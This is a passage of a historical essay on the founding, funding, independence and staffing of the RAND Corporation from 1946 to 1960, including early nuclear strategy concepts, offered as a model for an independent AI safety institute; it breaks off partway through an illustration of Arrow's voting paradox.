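# RAND and the Making of Nuclear Strategy, 1946–1960, and What an AI Safety Institute Could Copy

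## What RAND was and why the Air Force created it

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California. It began as Project RAND, a research contract that the US Army Air Forces gave to the Douglas Aircraft Company in 1945–46, and became an independent corporation in May 1948. The Air Force paid for most of its work until the early 1960s, and in those years its researchers developed much of the analysis and vocabulary of nuclear strategy. The historian Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997) calls RAND the pioneer among "think tanks", organisations that employ researchers to study policy, and probably the most successful of them. The name is short for "research and development", but according to American Heritage's *Scientists At War* (2025), General Curtis LeMay, whose office first supervised the project, later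 joked that it should have stood for "Research and No Development" because RAND never produced a weapon.

### A new weapon and no doctrine

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. The Army Air Forces were still part of the Army, and their leaders wanted a separate service, which Congress gave them in 1947. The bomb gave them a strong argument for independence, because at first no other service could deliver it. American security policy soon relied so heavily on the bomb that Air Force policy came close to being national policy.

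Nobody had a settled doctrine on what to attack with atomic bombs, how many a war would take or how the enemy would respond. Air commanders had learned conventional bombing by doing it, over years and many thousands of flights. But they had only two atomic attacks to learn from, both on a country without atomic bombs, so they could learn very little about a war in which both sides had them.

The Air Force was about to lose the civilians best placed to advise it. Thousands of scientists had worked for the armed forces during the war, but universities and industry paid far better than the peacetime civil service.

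### Wartime operations research

Some of those scientists had built weapons, and others had worked on a newer subject, operations research, which used mathematics and data to improve operations with the equipment already in service. Commanders had radar, long-range bombers and depth charges, but only a vague idea of how best to use them. British and American teams of physicists, chemists, zoologists, economists and mathematicians collected the records of recent operations, tried to explain the results, and predicted what a change in tactics would do.

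The British campaign against German submarines shows how much this could achieve. In the spring of 1941 the physicist P.M.S. Blackett joined Coastal Command, whose aircraft were attacking submarines often but damaging few. Its officers assumed that a submarine crew would sight an approaching aircraft two minutes before the attack and dive about 100 feet in that time, so they set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet. Blackett and his colleagues found that the assumption was correct on average but was the wrong basis for the setting. When a submarine had two minutes to dive, the pilot could no longer tell where it was and would almost certainly miss. Pilots could hit only the submarines they surprised, and these had reached only about 25 feet, well above the explosion. Coastal Command changed the setting to 25 feet. According to American Heritage, the results improved so much that captured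 German crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive.

By the end of the war, all Army Air Forces units had operations research departments, according to Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, and some scientists planned alongside the generals in Washington. Three of the men who later founded RAND had worked on the bombing campaigns of the B-29, the long-range bomber used against Japan. They were Edward Bowles, a radar researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who advised the secretary of war; Arthur Raymond, the chief engineer at Douglas Aircraft; and Raymond's assistant, Franklin Collbohm.

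But operations research depended on records. Blackett could correct the depth setting because Coastal Command had already flown the attacks, whereas nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. John Williams, who led RAND's mathematicians, argued in 1947 that success with small, isolated parts of warfare justified trying to analyze warfare as a whole. His argument understated how large a step this was, but the attempt, which RAND called systems analysis, became the core of its work.

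### The founding, 1944–1946

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, had started to worry about losing his scientists long before the war ended. On 7 November 1944 he asked his chief scientific adviser, Theodore von Kármán, to set aside the current war and plan research for the next one. A couple of months later he told his senior officers, all of them pilots, that the air force had relied on pilots for twenty years and could not go on doing so. Von Kármán and his advisory board responded with a multivolume report, *Toward New Horizons*, in which they urged the service to keep scientists permanently interested in its problems.

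Deciding where to put them was harder. According to American Heritage, Arnold ruled out a university because the work needed classified information, and a government office because of civil service pay. He had also ruled out industry, since a company that advised the air force while selling to it would have a conflict of interest. On 30 September 1945, Collbohm brought him an offer from Donald Douglas, the president of Douglas Aircraft, to house a group of civilians who would help plan future weapons. Arnold dropped his objection to industry. He and Douglas were old hunting and fishing friends, and Arnold's son had married Douglas's daughter. The next day Arnold met Douglas, Raymond, Collbohm and Bowles for lunch at Hamilton Field, an air base near San Francisco, and promised the project $10 million left over from his wartime research budget.

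Accounts differ on whose idea RAND was. Hounshell credits Arnold. In Asterisk's version, Collbohm walked into Arnold's office with the plan, and Arnold agreed before Collbohm had finished describing it. A RAND speaker told an Air Force audience in about 1955 that the idea came from talks in the Pentagon among Arnold, Robert Patterson of the War Department, General Lauris Norstad and "many others". More importantly, in all three accounts Arnold, a commander with money to spend, was already looking for a way to keep the scientists.

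Writers also disagree about when RAND began, mostly because they pick different events:

- In October 1945 the founders held their planning meeting at Hamilton Field.
- In December 1945 the project officially got under way, according to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*. The operations research society INFORMS uses the same month, in INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, for the establishment of the project under contract to Douglas.
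- By March 1946 Project RAND was operating as a separate division of Douglas. RAND's *Our History* gives 1946 as the year of creation and shows an original contract from that year.

RAND's first report, published in May 1946, was a design study for an artificial satellite. LeMay wanted the Air Force to treat space as an extension of the air, and he knew that the Navy had commissioned its own satellite studies, so he gave RAND three weeks. *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), a RAND anniversary volume, records that the report arrived two days before the Navy's. Few people paid attention to it then. The volume presents the study as an early case of foresight, which is fair, since the first satellite flew eleven years later, but the study was also part of the Air Force's rivalry with the Navy.

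### The separation from Douglas, 1948

The objection that Arnold had dropped in 1945 came back within about two years. Project RAND had a privileged relationship with the Air Force and influence over its plans, while Douglas, which housed RAND, wanted to sell the Air Force aircraft. By 1948, Hounshell writes, managers at Douglas had concluded that the apparent conflict of interest was hurting the company's chances of winning contracts. RAND's researchers felt increasingly out of place in a firm organised around making products.

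Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers* (1984) credits more of the initiative to the Air Force, which arranged the transfer with "Douglas's acquiescence". The RAND speaker of about 1955 did not mention a conflict. He called the Douglas contract "a matter of expediency" and said that the group had grown large enough for a permanent home. He may have been tactful, because he was talking to the client and contractors were still a large part of RAND's daily business. The conflict of interest is the better explanation, because Arnold had foreseen it and two independent histories report it.

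The Air Force chief of staff approved the separation in February 1948. RAND incorporated as an independent nonprofit on 14 May, helped by a loan from the Ford Foundation, and the Project RAND contract formally passed from Douglas to the new corporation on 1 November. Collbohm, who had directed the project at Douglas, became the corporation's president and stayed until 1967.

### The basic terms of nuclear strategy

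Strategic Air Command (SAC) was the part of the Air Force that held the long-range nuclear bombers and would have fought a nuclear war. RAND's best-known work was about what might happen to those bombers.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect losses greater than any gain. A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, usually to destroy the other side's nuclear forces. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the opponent's military forces rather than its cities.

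Suppose two hostile countries have 100 nuclear bombers each, and the first keeps all of its bombers on five airfields. The second country could destroy them all with five well-placed bombs. That would be a first strike, and also a counterforce attack because the targets are bombers. The first country would have nothing left to retaliate with, so its bombers might not deter anyone. Now suppose it scatters and shelters them so that 20 would survive the attack and reach the enemy's cities. It then has a second-strike capability, and the second country has to expect terrible losses if it attacks. The first country has 100 bombers in both cases, but its ability to deter depends on how many the attacker expects to survive.

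In the early 1950s this was a practical worry. SAC's first jet bombers had a short range, so the Air Force had to station many of them overseas, close enough to the Soviet Union to reach their targets, which also put them within reach of Soviet aircraft. According to RAND's anniversary volume, Air Force planners assumed they would somehow get enough warning to launch first.

### Dates, 1949–1960

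A handful of outside events changed the problems that RAND was working on, and sometimes changed them faster than a study could be finished.

- August 1949: The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, well ahead of the time that many American scientists had anticipated. Until then the United States could plan a nuclear war without planning to suffer a nuclear attack.
- June 1950: North Korea invaded South Korea, and the United States entered the war. American military spending more than tripled over the next three years.
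- November 1952: The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb, a device several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon of its own in August 1953. Bombs of this size made accuracy less important, and so made long-range missiles more attractive.
- October 1957: The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the 4th. In June RAND had warned the Air Force to expect a launch around 17 September, according to Time's *Top Hand at Rand*. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent, in about half an hour and not the many hours that a bomber needed.
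- 1960: The period ends with the last year of the Eisenhower administration. From January 1961 the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, adopted RAND's cost-benefit methods inside the Pentagon, and after that it becomes much harder to separate RAND's thinking from the government's.

### What there is to copy

RAND interests people who want an independent AI safety institute, which would study the dangers of the most capable AI systems without belonging to a company that builds them. They too face a new technology with little settled doctrine, and many of the experts work for organisations that have their own reasons for wanting particular answers. The question is which features of RAND produced its work, and which of those an AI safety institute could reproduce.

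Explanations of RAND's success differ. Hounshell points to the timing and circumstances of its founding and the habit of independent research that took hold there. The managers who introduced RAND's anniversary volume put more weight on the founders' rules: a broad mandate, close access to the Air Force without control by it, and as much freedom as possible to choose what to study. Their account should be read with some caution, because they were celebrating fifty years of a contract that both parties wanted to continue. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst who wrote another essay in the same volume, argued that RAND's reputation for innovation owed less to the research environment than to the stubbornness of people with radical ideas, who first had to get past sceptical colleagues and a nervous management.

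These explanations lead to different advice. An institute can write RAND's rules into its own charter and try to hire stubborn people, but it cannot recreate the circumstances of 1946, when RAND had a rich client, a new weapon and a generation of scientists looking for work. There is also some evidence that the legal form was not enough by itself. Other branches of the American military set up research centers on RAND's model during the 1950s, and in Hounshell's judgement none matched it.

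## How the Air Force contract paid for independent research

RAND's freedom depended at least as much on its Air Force contract as on its nonprofit charter. The contract provided a large sum at the start, covered almost anything to do with air warfare, and left supervision to a handful of senior officers.

### The terms of the contract

Because Arnold's $10 million was left over from the war, RAND did not have to win its first money study by study, and its founders could hire people before they knew exactly what those people would study. According to Asterisk, an average salary at the time was $200 a month. At that rate, $10 million would have paid the roughly 200 professionals RAND had assembled by 1948 for about twenty years. The money cannot have lasted nearly that long, because scientists earned more than the average and RAND bought a good deal of research from other firms. According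 to Hounshell, RAND's electronics department had a fifth of the research budget in 1949 and spent most of it on contracts with companies such as the Radio Corporation of America and Bell Telephone Laboratories.

LeMay's office wrote the statement of work in 1946. It called for RAND to carry out "scientific study and research on the broad subject of air warfare" and recommend "preferred" methods and equipment to the Air Force. The RAND speaker of about 1955 called "preferred" the key word. Both parties used it as an economist would, to mean the method that does a given job at the lowest cost or gives the most capability for a given budget. The statement did not specify a weapon to design or a report to deliver, and it described the program as "continuing", so RAND did not have to finish any particular project to keep its contract.

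The promise of independence comes from a related passage, in which the Air Force said its purpose was to obtain "independent objective analyses" of air warfare. Hounshell quotes the phrase as contract language, from a 1960 memo by the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter, while the speaker read it from Air Force Regulation 20-9. The contract and the regulation probably shared wording. The regulation may have mattered more day to day because it instructed the Air Force's own officers, who could not easily complain that RAND was overstepping when it disagreed with them.

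LeMay's supervision was brief, and by about 1955 the Directorate of Development Planning administered the contract. General Nathan Twining, the chief of staff, had recently added a Military Advisory Group of seven senior officers, whose jobs included plans, intelligence and logistics. The group met with RAND twice a year to discuss the research and advised Twining on how the Air Force should deal with RAND. At RAND, a committee of directors and division chiefs reviewed the research program, and a board of trustees set corporate policy. Frank Stanton, a trustee, recalled in a Columbia University oral history that very senior Air Force officers sometimes met with the board and attended the same briefings.

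RAND got its research topics in several ways. Strategic bombing came first, partly because many of the early staff had worked in the aircraft industry and partly because the Air Force had urgent decisions to make about bombers. Work on air defense began after General Carl Spaatz wrote to von Kármán in late 1946 to suggest that RAND might take it on. Von Kármán's advisory board consulted RAND, then replied that RAND could and would. In about 1954 the Air Force asked its headquarters agencies to list long-range problems that would suit RAND, and RAND was already studying or planning to study most of the problems they sent in. The speaker took this as a sign that RAND understood its client's needs, but it could equally mean that RAND had come to see the world as its client did.

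RAND could also decline a topic, though the one refusal the speaker described did not last. When the Air Force asked for research on logistics (supply, transport and maintenance), RAND replied that it had almost no competence in the field and recommended another organisation. The Air Force responded with arguments so compelling, the speaker said, that "we were forced to reconsider". RAND set up a logistics program, and the Air Materiel Command soon asked it to move into maintenance faster than it had planned.

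In Digby's *Early RAND* (2001), a collection of staff recollections, the engineer Ed Barlow remembered Collbohm's view that the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study or when to have a result, and certainly not what the answer should be. Collbohm applied the same rule to himself and let researchers go ahead even when, as Barlow knew, he disagreed with their subjects or conclusions.

### Fees and the Ford Foundation loan

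RAND had a little money it could spend without asking the Air Force. The government normally paid a nonprofit contractor's costs and often added a fee, which its managers could spend as they chose. By about 1955, RAND was using its earnings from government contracts to pay for some private research. Collbohm also spent fee money on first-class air tickets for staff making the seven-to-ten-hour flight to Washington.

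In April 1962 President Kennedy sent Congress the Bell Report, a review of government research contracts named after his budget director. It supported paying nonprofits such fees to carry them through dips in contract income and to fund some research of their own choosing, which would help them keep good scientists. About seven years later the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, reviewed the fees. Its report, *Need For Improved Guidelines In Contracting For Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors*, found that few of the nonprofits had spent much of their fees on independent research. GAO wanted agencies to stop paying fees for that purpose and instead approve such research as a contract cost where they thought it desirable. The nonprofits objected that the fees made them independent. They had a point, because under GAO's proposal they would need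 their sponsor's approval for each piece of independent research.

RAND left Douglas Aircraft with no capital of its own, and it had to pay its staff before the Air Force reimbursed it. In 1948 the Ford Foundation made RAND a large interest-free loan and guaranteed its borrowing from commercial lenders. Philanthropy Roundtable puts the resulting operating capital at $1 million. This backing also allowed RAND to put up its own building in Santa Monica. The Air Force could have advanced the working capital, as agencies later did for several other nonprofits, but RAND would then have depended on its client for its premises as well as its income.

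In 1952 Ford enlarged the loan so RAND could study subjects outside its usual Air Force work, including computers, industrial cost analysis and social problems. Asterisk calls the Ford money a grant, but Hounshell and Philanthropy Roundtable both describe a loan. Because the money was a loan, RAND could not live off it like an endowment and still needed a client.

### What the funding shares measure

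Asterisk gives two seemingly conflicting sets of figures for how much of RAND the Air Force paid for. Air Force contracts made up 56 percent of RAND's work in the 1950s, and other sponsors accounted for 7 percent. But the Air Force's share of RAND's outside funding fell from 95 percent at the start to 68 percent in 1959. The article attributes both sets to political scientist Smith's book-length case study, *The RAND Corporation* (1966), and cites page 167 for the 56 percent.

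The percentages have different denominators. The 56 percent is a share of all RAND's work, including work it sponsored itself, while the 95 and 68 percent are shares of outside funding. Without the self-sponsored work, the Air Force has 56 of the remaining 63 points, or about 89 percent, which falls between 95 and 68 as an average for the decade should. The 7 percent for other sponsors is also plausible. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program, became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physics department in the early 1950s, and that department had taken 9 percent of the research budget in 1949.

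Asterisk's description of the remaining 37 percent as RAND's own basic research, paid for out of its contract profits, is harder to believe because fees were too small. GAO put the fees of government-sponsored nonprofits at about $9 million a year in the late 1960s, when federal agencies were committing more than $200 million a year to research centers run by nonprofits. The two categories may not match exactly, but the figures suggest a fee of a few percent. RAND may have had better terms in the 1950s, but surely not fees ten times as high.

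GAO's survey contains a more likely explanation. Some nonprofits charged most of their independent research to their contracts, and the auditors saw little difference between that research and the kind paid for by fees. RAND could have charged its research this way more easily than most, since its statement of work covered nearly everything. Much of the 37 percent was therefore probably research that RAND chose for itself and charged to the Air Force contract. If so, RAND had room for basic research mainly because the contract was so broad, though the fee also helped.

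Time reported a separate 95 percent figure, the share of RAND's "brainpower" that Collbohm put into military research. This figure includes military work for any client, so it doesn't measure the Air Force's share of RAND's funding.

### Findings the Air Force did not want

The best evidence that RAND was free in practice, not just on paper, comes from studies that went against the Air Force's interests. SAC fought RAND's advice on bomber bases in the mid-1950s. Later, according to Asterisk, the Air Force commissioned a study of Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missile, to show that it was inferior to Air Force bombers. RAND concluded that Polaris was superior. In 1959 another RAND study challenged the effectiveness of the B-70, a supersonic bomber the Air Force wanted to build.

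Polaris is the more telling case because the Air Force had picked the question and had an answer in mind, and a rival service stood to gain from the opposite answer. But Asterisk's account is brief and gives no title, author or date for the study. It would be good to know how strongly RAND stated its conclusion and who outside the Air Force got to read it.

Also in 1959, the Air Force froze RAND's budget. Asterisk attributes the freeze "presumably" to the disputes and to budget cuts, but the cuts alone might explain it. By the same account, the Air Force's own budget had been falling since 1955, both in absolute terms and relative to the other services. The freeze is also consistent with the drop in the Air Force's share of outside funding to 68 percent, since new clients were adding money while the Air Force was not.

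The conflict came into the open in 1962, when Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on defense consultants and Eugene Zuckert, the secretary of the Air Force, tried to rein RAND in. His deputy, Max Golden, met Collbohm to seek a compromise and described the meeting in a memo of 28 April, which Hounshell found in LeMay's papers. According to Golden, Collbohm insisted that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it down immediately. After listening for over an hour, Golden told him that the Air Force, unlike RAND, did not have "the callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest", and that "with a gun at our head" he was authorised to accept the old terms. Two days after the memo, the President sent Congress the Bell Report, which argued for giving nonprofits some money of their own.

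Golden had just lost the negotiation he was reporting, so he had some reason to make Collbohm sound unreasonable. The quarrel was also over the terms of RAND's contract, and nobody was asking RAND to change a finding. Even so, the outcome shows how much the Air Force needed RAND. The secretary of the Air Force, with Congress behind him, could not get RAND to accept new terms, even though most of its money came from the Air Force.

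### Why the Air Force put up with it

The simplest reason is that the Air Force had come to depend on RAND and had not had time to build the same competence in its own ranks. By 1962 it could also use other nonprofits, including Analytic Services, which had done quick analyses of immediate problems for it since 1958. But none of them could replace RAND's staff and sixteen years of studies at short notice, and Collbohm evidently knew this.

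RAND also helped the Air Force in its contests with the other services. Its missile research helped position the Air Force to take command of the intercontinental missile program in 1954, a gain that far outweighed any harm RAND's unwelcome studies had done it up to then. An adviser with a reputation for independence is also more useful in an argument with the Navy than one that always sides with its client.

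RAND also delivered its criticism in private, which made it easier for the Air Force to accept. Green's *Science, Government, and the Case of RAND* (1968) quotes an internal Air Force study of about 1952 that compared the arrangement to the "lawyer-client relationship". The study argued that RAND should not represent more than one of the three services, because they would inevitably compete for budgets and missions. Collbohm agreed. Barlow recalled that Collbohm wanted no client but the Air Force, and that staff understood they were not to discuss their findings outside Air Force circles.

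Rising budgets made it even easier for the Air Force to tolerate criticism from RAND. In the early 1950s, when the Korean War had multiplied military spending, a study critical of one program did not threaten the whole service. By 1959 money was tighter, and a RAND report against the B-70 could do real damage.

The Air Force's tolerance faded in the 1960s, mainly because RAND acquired a second powerful client. McNamara's office hired RAND researchers and adopted budgeting methods that RAND had developed for the Air Force and the Air Force had rejected. It also paid for more and more RAND research, which often contradicted the Air Force's positions. The Air Force responded by building up its own systems analysis, largely without RAND, and in 1966 RAND decided to move into domestic social policy. The Air Force contract survived, but after the mid-1960s it was no longer the close partnership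 that had produced the work of the 1950s. RAND's anniversary volume gives a milder account, describing a relationship that was strained at times but always survived.

### Whether military money distorted the research

None of this answers a deeper objection that a sponsor can decide what researchers study without interfering with their conclusions. Historians have debated this about American science as a whole. As Hounshell presents the debate, Paul Forman began it in 1985 by claiming that military funding had changed the content of physics, particularly quantum electronics, as well as the institutions that did the research. Stuart Leslie extended the argument in a book on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford. Two reviewers, Roger Geiger and Daniel Kevles, replied that Leslie had shown how military money made the two universities grow, but not that it turned science away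 from a path it would otherwise have taken. In their view, the money mostly paid for more of what scientists were already doing.

The disagreement is about what would have happened without the money, which is especially hard to say for RAND because RAND had never existed without it. But one can look at individual researchers. The economist Kenneth Arrow came to RAND in the summer of 1948, still looking for a good dissertation topic. Olaf Helmer, a philosopher on the staff, was bothered by the way his colleagues applied game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to the United States and the Soviet Union. The theory assumes that each player has a utility function, a consistent scale for how much it values each outcome. A person might have one, but a country contains millions of people who want different things. Arrow said that another economist had already dealt with the problem, and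 Helmer asked Arrow to write an explanation. The result was *Social Choice and Individual Values*, a study of when individual preferences can combine into a consistent collective choice. It was a RAND memorandum in 1949, then Arrow's dissertation, and later one of the works for which he received the Nobel Prize.

A Cold War question set the direction of Arrow's work, which supports Forman's side. But "distortion" seems the wrong word, since the result was basic economics of no special use to the Air Force.

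RAND's research on weapons development is a less comfortable example. A small group of economists under Burton Klein, with Collbohm's encouragement, studied how the military developed new technology and concluded that it planned too rigidly. Klein published the argument in *Fortune* in May 1958, so an Air Force contractor was publicly criticising a style of management that parts of the Air Force favoured. The same project also produced two classic papers, by Richard Nelson and by Arrow, on why private firms invest too little in basic research. Hounshell thinks these owed more to the alarm over Sputnik than to the group's own case studies. They gave a theoretical basis to American scientists' existing argument that the government should spend more on basic research. The Air Force did not have to ask for that conclusion, because it suited the researchers themselves.

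Hounshell likewise argues that Cold War assumptions influenced which problems people across RAND chose, how they approached them and what they concluded. Green, a political scientist and critic of deterrence theory, wrote that RAND had published nothing that questioned the basic premises of American policy. If he was right, RAND's independence had a fairly clear limit. Its analysts could tell the Air Force that it had put its bombers in the wrong place or that the Navy had the better missile, but they worked within the policy that those weapons served.

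It is less clear that the sponsor drew this boundary. Green put much of the blame on RAND's methods, which he thought only looked neutral, and his own example supports him. A RAND study of urban transport, published in 1965, compared cars with railways but left out air travel, although planes and fast trains compete directly between the cities of the northeast. The Ford Foundation paid for most of the study, and the military had nothing to gain from the omission.

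The Air Force's money limited what RAND's staff could work on without anyone having to give an order. In 1960 Barlow told Collbohm he was tired of Air Force problems and would like to find other, perhaps more constructive, things to study. Collbohm said he was free to do so, but there would be no money to pay him. Barlow left RAND soon afterwards.

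## How RAND recruited and organised its researchers

The Air Force contract called for research on air warfare but let RAND decide what kinds of people should do it. At first most of the work was engineering. By the end of 1948, RAND also had departments of economics and social science. Their members were supposed to work on the same problems as the engineers, though they did so only sometimes.

### The search for "military worth"

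The change began in a small group called the Evaluation of Military Worth Section. Its job was to build a general theory of "military worth", a common scale for judging how much a weapon, a tactic or a target contributes to winning a war. With such a scale, the Air Force could compare a new bomber with a better radar. The idea came from the Applied Mathematics Panel, a wartime government group led by the mathematician Warren Weaver, but the war ended before the panel turned it into usable methods. Three of the panel's former staff, John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, took up the idea again at RAND, with Weaver as a consultant.

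In December 1946 Williams and Helmer met Weaver and several other consultants to plan the section's research. According to Hounshell, they disagreed mainly over how far to go beyond what they could measure. Samuel Wilks, a Princeton mathematician, wanted to stay close to hard data on what weapons do, how many are available and how well countermeasures work. He called this "weapon-target coverage analysis". For example, if each bomb has a 30 percent chance of destroying an airfield, five bombs dropped independently have about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵), and bombing trials can show whether the 30 percent is right. Wilks warned that results would become less reliable the further RAND moved from such data.

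Helmer wanted to study how people make decisions under uncertainty by looking at their behaviour and circumstances. In the airfield example, he would also have asked what the enemy would do after losing the airfield, which no one could learn from a bombing trial.

Wilks had a good point about reliability, but his program would have left RAND with little to say about the Air Force's biggest decisions, which depended on what an enemy would do. The group settled on something closer to Helmer's approach, and Hounshell credits that choice with some of RAND's best research. The arguments continued, and the section soon split into departments of Mathematics, Economics and Social Science.

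### Did Williams bring in the social scientists?

Williams usually gets the credit for bringing in social scientists. In Asterisk's account, he told LeMay that RAND needed "every facet of human knowledge", and LeMay urged him to hire whoever he needed. According to American Heritage, Helmer had the idea first, in early 1947, and Williams adopted it and won over Collbohm and then LeMay. The engineers were doubtful because they considered social science soft and unscientific.

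Hounshell found no direct evidence that Williams played this role. He concluded from the records that the Military Worth Section had probably included social scientists from the start, as the wartime panel had. The date of the planning meeting also fits badly with the story, since Helmer was already arguing for the study of behaviour in December 1946. Still, Asterisk takes the LeMay quotation from a 2005 book about the RAND physicist Herman Kahn, published after Hounshell's article, so there may be evidence that Hounshell had not seen.

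The evidence for what Williams did next is firmer. In September 1947 he arranged an invitation-only conference in New York to interest leading social scientists in RAND. The guests included the political scientist Bernard Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch, the sociologists Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the screenwriter Leo Rosten. The catalogue entry for RAND's verbatim record, *New York Conference of Social Scientists* (1948), describes the meeting as the first step in starting a social science program. That description is compatible with Hounshell's finding if the section had a few social scientists in 1946 and the conference led to proper departments headed by well-known people. Williams probably deserves the credit for the recruiting, but the idea seems to have been older.

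Collbohm had to allay the recruits' fears about joining a newly independent nonprofit, according to *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2012), a biographical thesis on the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall. They officially joined in the summer of 1948, most of a year after the conference. Hitch ran Economics from Santa Monica, and Speier ran Social Science from Washington.

### Seven departments

Hounshell gives the departments' shares of the research budget for the first half of 1949:

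| Department | Share of budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 29% | Long-range missiles and satellites |
| Electronics | 20% | Radar, communications and countermeasures |
| Aircraft | 13% | Bombers and their support |
| Mathematics | 12% | Methods for optimisation and decision-making |
| Social Science | 11% | Soviet behaviour and wartime morale |
| Nuclear Physics | 9% | Nuclear-powered aircraft and bomb effects |
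| Economics | 6% | Allocation of resources and the effects of bombing |

The three departments that came out of the Military Worth Section had 29 percent of the budget, the same as Missiles alone. Economics, which produced much of RAND's best-known work in the 1950s, had the smallest share. These figures are a poor guide to staff numbers, because Electronics spent most of its money on outside contracts and economists had no hardware to pay for. But the strategists were certainly a small minority. Schutte puts them at no more than 25 among several hundred researchers, and some came from other departments, like Kahn, who started in physics.

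RAND modelled its departments on those of a research university. This made it easier to recruit academics, because a mathematician who came to RAND still had mathematicians for colleagues, published in mathematical journals and could return to a university. But much of the project work drew on several departments. Hounshell describes the result as an early "matrix organization", in which each researcher has a home department and also joins project teams.

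One mixed team worked on the air defense study that Ed Barlow led from 1949. Barlow, who had designed radar before he came to RAND, drew a flow chart for the analysis and appointed experts for each box, including the Soviet threat, fighter design, ground radar, antiaircraft guns, bombing tactics and more than a dozen other subjects. James Digby recalled in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996) that several members of the team "labored mightily" to put the pieces together. This was hard because each expert's findings could affect the others' work. If the radar experts found that the defenders would get ten minutes' less warning, the fighter designers might need an aircraft that climbed faster, and the estimates of how many bombers got through would change.

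Department heads had their own budgets and chose their own staff, including people from outside their disciplines. According to Asterisk, the mathematics department hired an anthropologist and the aeronautics department hired a physician. In one case, mathematicians modelling how drugs flow through the bloodstream found a way to solve a class of differential equations, and the method later helped in calculating missile trajectories.

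The economist Burton Klein, in Digby's collection of recollections, credited Williams with designing RAND's building so that people from different departments would meet. Collbohm read every research memorandum and walked around the offices to talk to the people who had written them. After one talk about Klein's work on weapons development, he sent Klein to two colleagues who had studied wartime radar. They taught Klein something he had missed, that testing even crude hardware can save a great deal of time and money. Collbohm also asked pointed questions at weekly meetings of department heads to encourage joint research, but Klein thought these did less good than the individual conversations.

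### Friction between departments

The social scientists in Washington missed all of this. Schutte writes that their distance from Santa Monica kept them out of many major studies, worsened disagreements over method and led to lasting distrust. Marshall spent most of 1949 in the Washington office, working on a statistical study of mental illness, and had little contact with the rest of RAND. Then he went to Santa Monica for a month and spent three or four evenings a week at Williams's house playing Kriegspiel, chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces. Hitch invited him back the next summer to work on Soviet economic targets, and he stayed in California for about two decades.

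Putting people in the same building did not always get them to work together. An electronic door separated the physicists from everyone else because their work was secret. American Heritage reports that physicists regarded the analysis of strategy as peripheral to real science, while many social scientists and economists thought the physicists were arrogant and knew nothing about politics. The engineers and economists had a more useful quarrel about money. Engineers tended to treat a budget as an arbitrary obstacle put up by bureaucrats. Marshall and the other economists tried to convince them that it reflected real scarcity, because if the Air Force buys a more expensive bomber, it has to give up something else. This quarrel was central to RAND's job, because its contract called for "preferred" methods and equipment, and one can't say which bomber is preferable without knowing what else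 the money could buy.

### Recruiting through acquaintances

RAND found many of its people through friends and former colleagues. Goldhamer needed a statistician for the mental illness study and asked around at the University of Chicago, where he had been a professor. Allen Wallis, who taught statistics there, recommended Marshall. Wallis had helped run the Statistical Research Group, part of Weaver's wartime panel to which Wilks had also belonged. Marshall knew little about RAND, but it offered him 50 percent more than his only other job offer, and he started in January 1949. According to Schutte, such generous pay was not unusual.

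RAND also recruited through the Cowles Commission, a research group at Chicago that was making economics more mathematical. Its members included Tjalling Koopmans and Jacob Marschak. In 1949 RAND hired the commission to work on the theory of resource allocation. Hounshell stresses that the contract also got economists whom Cowles was already supporting interested in RAND's problems. Marshall had worked on his master's thesis at Cowles, and Kenneth Arrow was a research associate there when he first came to RAND.

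Arrow came for the summer, as many academics did. Summer visits let RAND and the academics try each other out before anyone gave up a university post. The mathematician Richard Bellman spent a couple of summers there, then left a tenured job at Stanford in 1952 to join full-time. Herbert Simon, a political scientist who also consulted for Cowles, became a RAND consultant in 1952 and kept his chair at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. At RAND he met Allen Newell, with whom he wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs. RAND could also buy very small amounts of a famous person's time, as when it paid the mathematician John von Neumann $200 a month for the thinking he did while shaving.

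RAND's permanent staff were mostly young, with an average age under 30 in 1950, according to Asterisk. Many had served in the war, but according to Digby few had studied the strategy of air warfare, and Paxson got the library to buy the writings of Sun Tzu, an ancient Chinese strategist. Schutte argues that inexperience mattered less than usual because nobody, not even a Nobel laureate, was an expert on thermonuclear war. He relies heavily on interviews with Marshall, who was one of the young staff. Still, the argument is plausible for strategy, but much less so for radar or aircraft design, where experience counted and RAND hired people who had it.

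RAND also made an effort to keep its staff. When Barlow caught polio in 1952 and was bedridden for months, RAND kept paying him and supplied a safe and security services so he could work on classified material at home.

### Arrow's answer to Helmer

Arrow's best-known contribution began when Helmer asked him whether a country can have a utility function. In reply, Arrow mentioned the work of Abram Bergson, an economist who had written about how to rank outcomes for a whole society. But Bergson had assumed that such a ranking existed, and Arrow asked whether one could construct it from individuals' preferences.

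Suppose a country consists of three equally large groups and faces a crisis abroad. It can fight, negotiate or withdraw, and the groups rank these options as follows:

- Group 1 prefers fighting to negotiating, and negotiating to withdrawing.
- Group 2 prefers negotiating to withdrawing, and withdrawing to fighting.
- Group 3 prefers withdrawing to fighting, and fighting to negotiating.

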